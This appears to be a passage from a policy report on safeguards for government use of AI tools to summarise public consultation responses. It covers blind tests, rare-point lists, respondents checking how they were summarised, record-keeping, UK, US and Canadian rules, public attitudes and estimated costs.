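Having experts read the long submissions themselves, as the Independent Water Commission did, keeps detailed evidence from being reduced to a label. It also addresses a concern that organisations raised in the transport department's 2023 research, that software might disregard an important point made only once or miss meaning that an experienced official would recognise.

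Reading 300 submissions of 5,000 words each would take roughly 100 hours at four words a second. Officials would read many of them anyway.

The weakness of reading only selected responses in full is that officials may choose the wrong ones. Organisations are easy to identify, but it is harder to pick out individuals with relevant experience, such as the courier with no mobile signal in her valley. The form could ask whether and how the proposal would directly affect the respondent, and officials could read those answers in full too. In a disability benefits consultation, that could include nearly everyone, so the department would still have to take a sample.

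### A separate report of rare points

A department could publish rare points, such as CAT's golden insights, in an annex, with the response numbers and a line on what officials decided about each. The driving-test consultation produced about 380 such points, so at three minutes each the annex would take about 19 hours.

A minister can't use a list of 380 points, so officials need a way to sort them. The American test for a significant comment works well here. A point passes if, assuming it's true, the proposal would have to change. The courier's log and the wheelchair user's need for a taxi stop pass easily, but a complaint about potholes doesn't.

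Officials who read a random sample of responses before they see the tool's list would catch some of the rare points that CAT misses. The evidence for this safeguard is thinner than for a blind test of common themes, because nobody has measured how many rare points CAT misses.

### Letting respondents check how they were summarised

The person who wrote a response is best placed to spot a misreading of it. Dembrane, a Dutch start-up, applies this idea in meetings, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). Participants record their small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes them and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge and refine its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, with cities including Amsterdam and Vienna.

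Those figures show demand, not accuracy. Participants may be as prone to anchoring as anyone else, but unlike a reviewer, they know what they meant. Consultation Guru also points out that better analysis does not make an unrepresentative group representative.

A council could adapt the idea for written consultations by emailing each respondent the themes it had recorded. The person who sent response 6 would see only "lost trade" and could reply that the council had missed the minibus. If 5 per cent of 5,000 respondents replied and each reply took five minutes to handle, the work would take about 21 hours. Anonymous respondents couldn't take part. A campaign could ask its supporters to demand extra themes, so officials would need to check each request against the original response.

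DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and DSIT leaves complaints to each department. That is a reasonable case for having no formal appeals process, but correcting an error can be much simpler than hearing an appeal.

### Keeping a record

A record lets a court, an auditor or the department itself work out what happened, although it doesn't prevent errors. The questions that Ascher and his colleagues put to an American agency make a good checklist. They asked about the product, the instructions, the output and the checks, as well as how the agency had chosen and bought the tool, whether anyone had adapted it, what data its developer had trained it on, and whether outsiders had used it on the agency's behalf.

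For a consultation, the department should also keep the original responses, the tool's unedited labels, and the briefing sent to the minister. Saving the instructions alone isn't enough, because companies withdraw old models and a newer one may give different answers. Storage is cheap, and the main drawback is that the record may embarrass the department if it checked too little.

### What current rules require

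Britain's central government departments must list certain algorithmic tools on a public register. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), applies this rule to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that deal directly with the public. Departments and their agencies had recently added 26 records, and devolved and local bodies ten, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

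DSIT arguably didn't have to register Consult, since it says the tool makes no decisions and has no public users. Its entry is still fairly candid. It describes each processing step, names the model, and includes the weak theme-labelling result from the 2024 test. But DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, although the model comes from OpenAI and runs on Microsoft's cloud service. The entry put Consult in the "pre-deployment" phase in May 2025, after the Scottish Government had used it on a live consultation. It also doesn't list the consultations that have used Consult, so people who responded to one can't learn from the register how officials handled their responses.

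In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), M-25-21, requires agencies to list their AI uses each year. It also requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

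The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not class its Denver pilot as high-impact. That is reasonable for summaries that officials use to find comments, but less convincing for draft replies, because a court judges a rule partly on the replies the agency publishes. Even if EPA reclassified the pilot, it could still be exempt, because OMB exempts small, temporary pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. According to the National Law Review, EPA classes only one of its deployed AI tools as high-impact, and that one helps to choose hazardous-waste sites for inspection.

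Canada has the most demanding procedure of the three, but it probably doesn't apply to most consultations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, and to give people notice before decisions. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. But the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as those that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A summary of views on a national AI strategy seems unlikely to support a decision of that kind.

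All three systems focus on either the tool or the decision, and a consultation summary doesn't fit neatly into either category. None clearly requires a department to tell respondents that it used AI on their consultation, or to test the tool on their answers.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but has proposed rules for agencies that use it anyway. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, calls for agencies to disclose when and how they use AI and which AI they use, test it before use, have people verify its output, provide a complaints procedure, and publish reports comparing its results with human work.

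The proposed comparison with human work would be the most useful addition to current practice, especially if someone other than the developer carried it out. The demand that systems be free from bias against protected groups is harder to meet, because no agency can prove that its software or its staff are unbiased. Skerry also argues that verifying an AI-built evidence record would probably take longer than having experts build it. That may be true of researching a rule, but it is less likely to be true of checking labels. Consult's reviewers typically checked an answer in about half the time that DSIT's labellers seem to have needed to code one from scratch.

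In an essay for Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards: fidelity to what people said, preservation of disagreement, traceability, a way for people to contest how they were represented, and a clear connection to decisions. Most technical proposals lack the last, though even a perfect summary achieves little if nobody can tell what the government did with it.

H.R. 67, the Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act, is the bill in Congress that deals most directly with this subject, and it would encourage AI use without adding these protections. It is mainly about reviewing existing rules, but Skerry says it would also add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

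### What the public thinks

The 2023 transport research involved workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow and interviews with people and organisations that deal with government. Most participants had little experience of consultations, and their comfort with AI analysis depended on accurate results. The researchers concluded that the public would probably hold AI to a higher standard than it holds people. Participants wanted the department to start small and compare the tool's results with human analysis, and it later did both. The research is now mainly of historical interest, because many participants were seeing ChatGPT for the first time.

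Nesta's study is more specific. In May and June 2025, 144 people broadly reflecting the UK population learned about Consult in sessions lasting about three and a half hours, then discussed it and voted:

| View of Consult | Agreed or positive | Neutral | Disagreed or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about its use in public services | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| It will benefit the consultation process | 67% | 22% | 10% |
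| The benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 24% | 34% |

People could choose up to three safeguards, and 85 per cent chose human oversight, while more than half chose clear records. They wanted officials to check more responses when the subject was sensitive or local. Even after hearing how the Incubator for AI planned to deal with people manipulating the model, more than three-quarters were still concerned about it. The Incubator replied that it would commission attacks on its own tool to find weaknesses, and that human oversight would help protect it.

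These results probably overstate support among the general public. Nesta worked with the Incubator, which checked the videos about the tool for accuracy and balance, and participants' trust in the public sector's use of AI rose from 34 to 45 per cent during the sessions. Most respondents to a consultation will get a sentence or two of explanation at most. A June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults, reported by the research programme RAi UK, found that people were becoming more cautious about AI in general, but it doesn't establish what they think about its use in consultations.

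### Objections to adding safeguards

Ministers who already think that consultation delays policy won't welcome more procedure. If the rules for using AI become too demanding, departments may go back to coding a small sample by hand, which would leave most responses unread, or avoid consulting at all. But organisations in the 2023 research doubted that analysis was the main cause of delay. They thought governments were often slow to publish because the responses were politically awkward. If they are right, a few extra days of checking would add little to the delay.

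A stronger objection is that departments never tested human analysis this way. They didn't publish error rates for contractors or send respondents the codes that a junior official had assigned to their answers. When the Department for Transport reviewed earlier research, it found no case in which separate human teams had drawn up themes from the same responses and compared them. Requiring such tests only for AI could lead a department to choose a worse method because nobody had measured its faults.

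It is sensible to apply the safeguards that take little effort to both contractors and software, since contractors can also give response numbers, list rare points and publish their themes. A blind test with two human coders measures how much people disagree, so it would show when the software was the better choice. Lazar and Manuali's point about repeated bias is still a reason to be somewhat stricter with software.

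### Matching safeguards to risks

| Risk | Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare point never becomes a theme | Officials read a random sample before seeing the tool's list; a separate list of rare points | The sampling arithmetic is sound; nobody has tested the rare-point list blind | About 8 hours per question for 300 answers |
| The tool misunderstands a common theme | Blind test on the same consultation | Good: reviewers have found such themes in real consultations | About 4 hours per question |
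| Reviewers accept wrong labels | People code before seeing the tool's labels | Good: experiments show that suggestions change people's labels | Included in the blind test |
| The report contains an invented claim | Response numbers and automatic quotation checks | Strong for quotations, weaker for paraphrases | Little if the tool supplies the numbers |
| A label hides detailed evidence | People read key submissions in full | Mostly interviews in which officials recalled responses that changed policy | About 20 minutes per 5,000 words |
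| Slanted instructions tilt the counts | Dated, published instructions and model version | Some: publication exposed uneven rules in New Zealand | Almost nothing |
| Campaigns or bots inflate a theme | Separate reporting; checks on how responses arrived | Worked against crude bots; doubtful against careful ones | Varies with the size of the campaign |
| The tool misreads an individual | Respondents check their own labels | In use at meetings; little evidence for written consultations | About 21 hours if 250 people reply |
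| People feel misled about the use of AI | Notice before they respond | Surveys show that people want openness; the effect on response rates is unclear | Almost nothing |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | A saved record of inputs, outputs and edits | Indirect: courts already use such records to test official accounts | Little storage, some staff discipline |

A small consultation such as Mill Street needs very few of these safeguards. If 300 people send 50 words each, one official can read everything in about an hour, though logging the points takes longer. Officials should read all the responses and draft their own list of themes first, then use a model to look for points they missed. The form should mention the model, and the report to councillors should give response numbers and include any single response that could change the plan. The council should keep the responses and the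 model's output on file.

A contested national consultation needs much more. The department should tell people about the tool, fix its instructions before seeing any counts, report campaigns separately, and publish the full list of themes. Someone outside the team that built the tool should run the blind test. The main work for a consultation with ten open questions might look like this:

| Task | Approximate staff hours |
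|---|---|
| Two people code 200 answers per question without seeing the tool's labels | 40 |
| Officials read 300 random answers per question before seeing the tool's themes | 80 |
| Policy experts read 300 long submissions | 105 |
| Officials consider 400 rare points | 20 |
| Total | 245 |

That is about six and a half weeks' work for one person, or less than a fortnight for a team of four. At an assumed £40 an hour, it would cost just under £10,000. The Department for Transport puts the cost of a medium-sized consultation at £80,000 to £100,000 and expects CAT to save at least half of that, so it could pay for all these checks and keep most of the saving. If time ran short, the department could leave out the emails asking respondents to check their labels, and delay publishing the responses until staff had removed personal details. It should do the blind test and read the long submissions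 before the minister decides, because errors found afterwards are much harder to correct.
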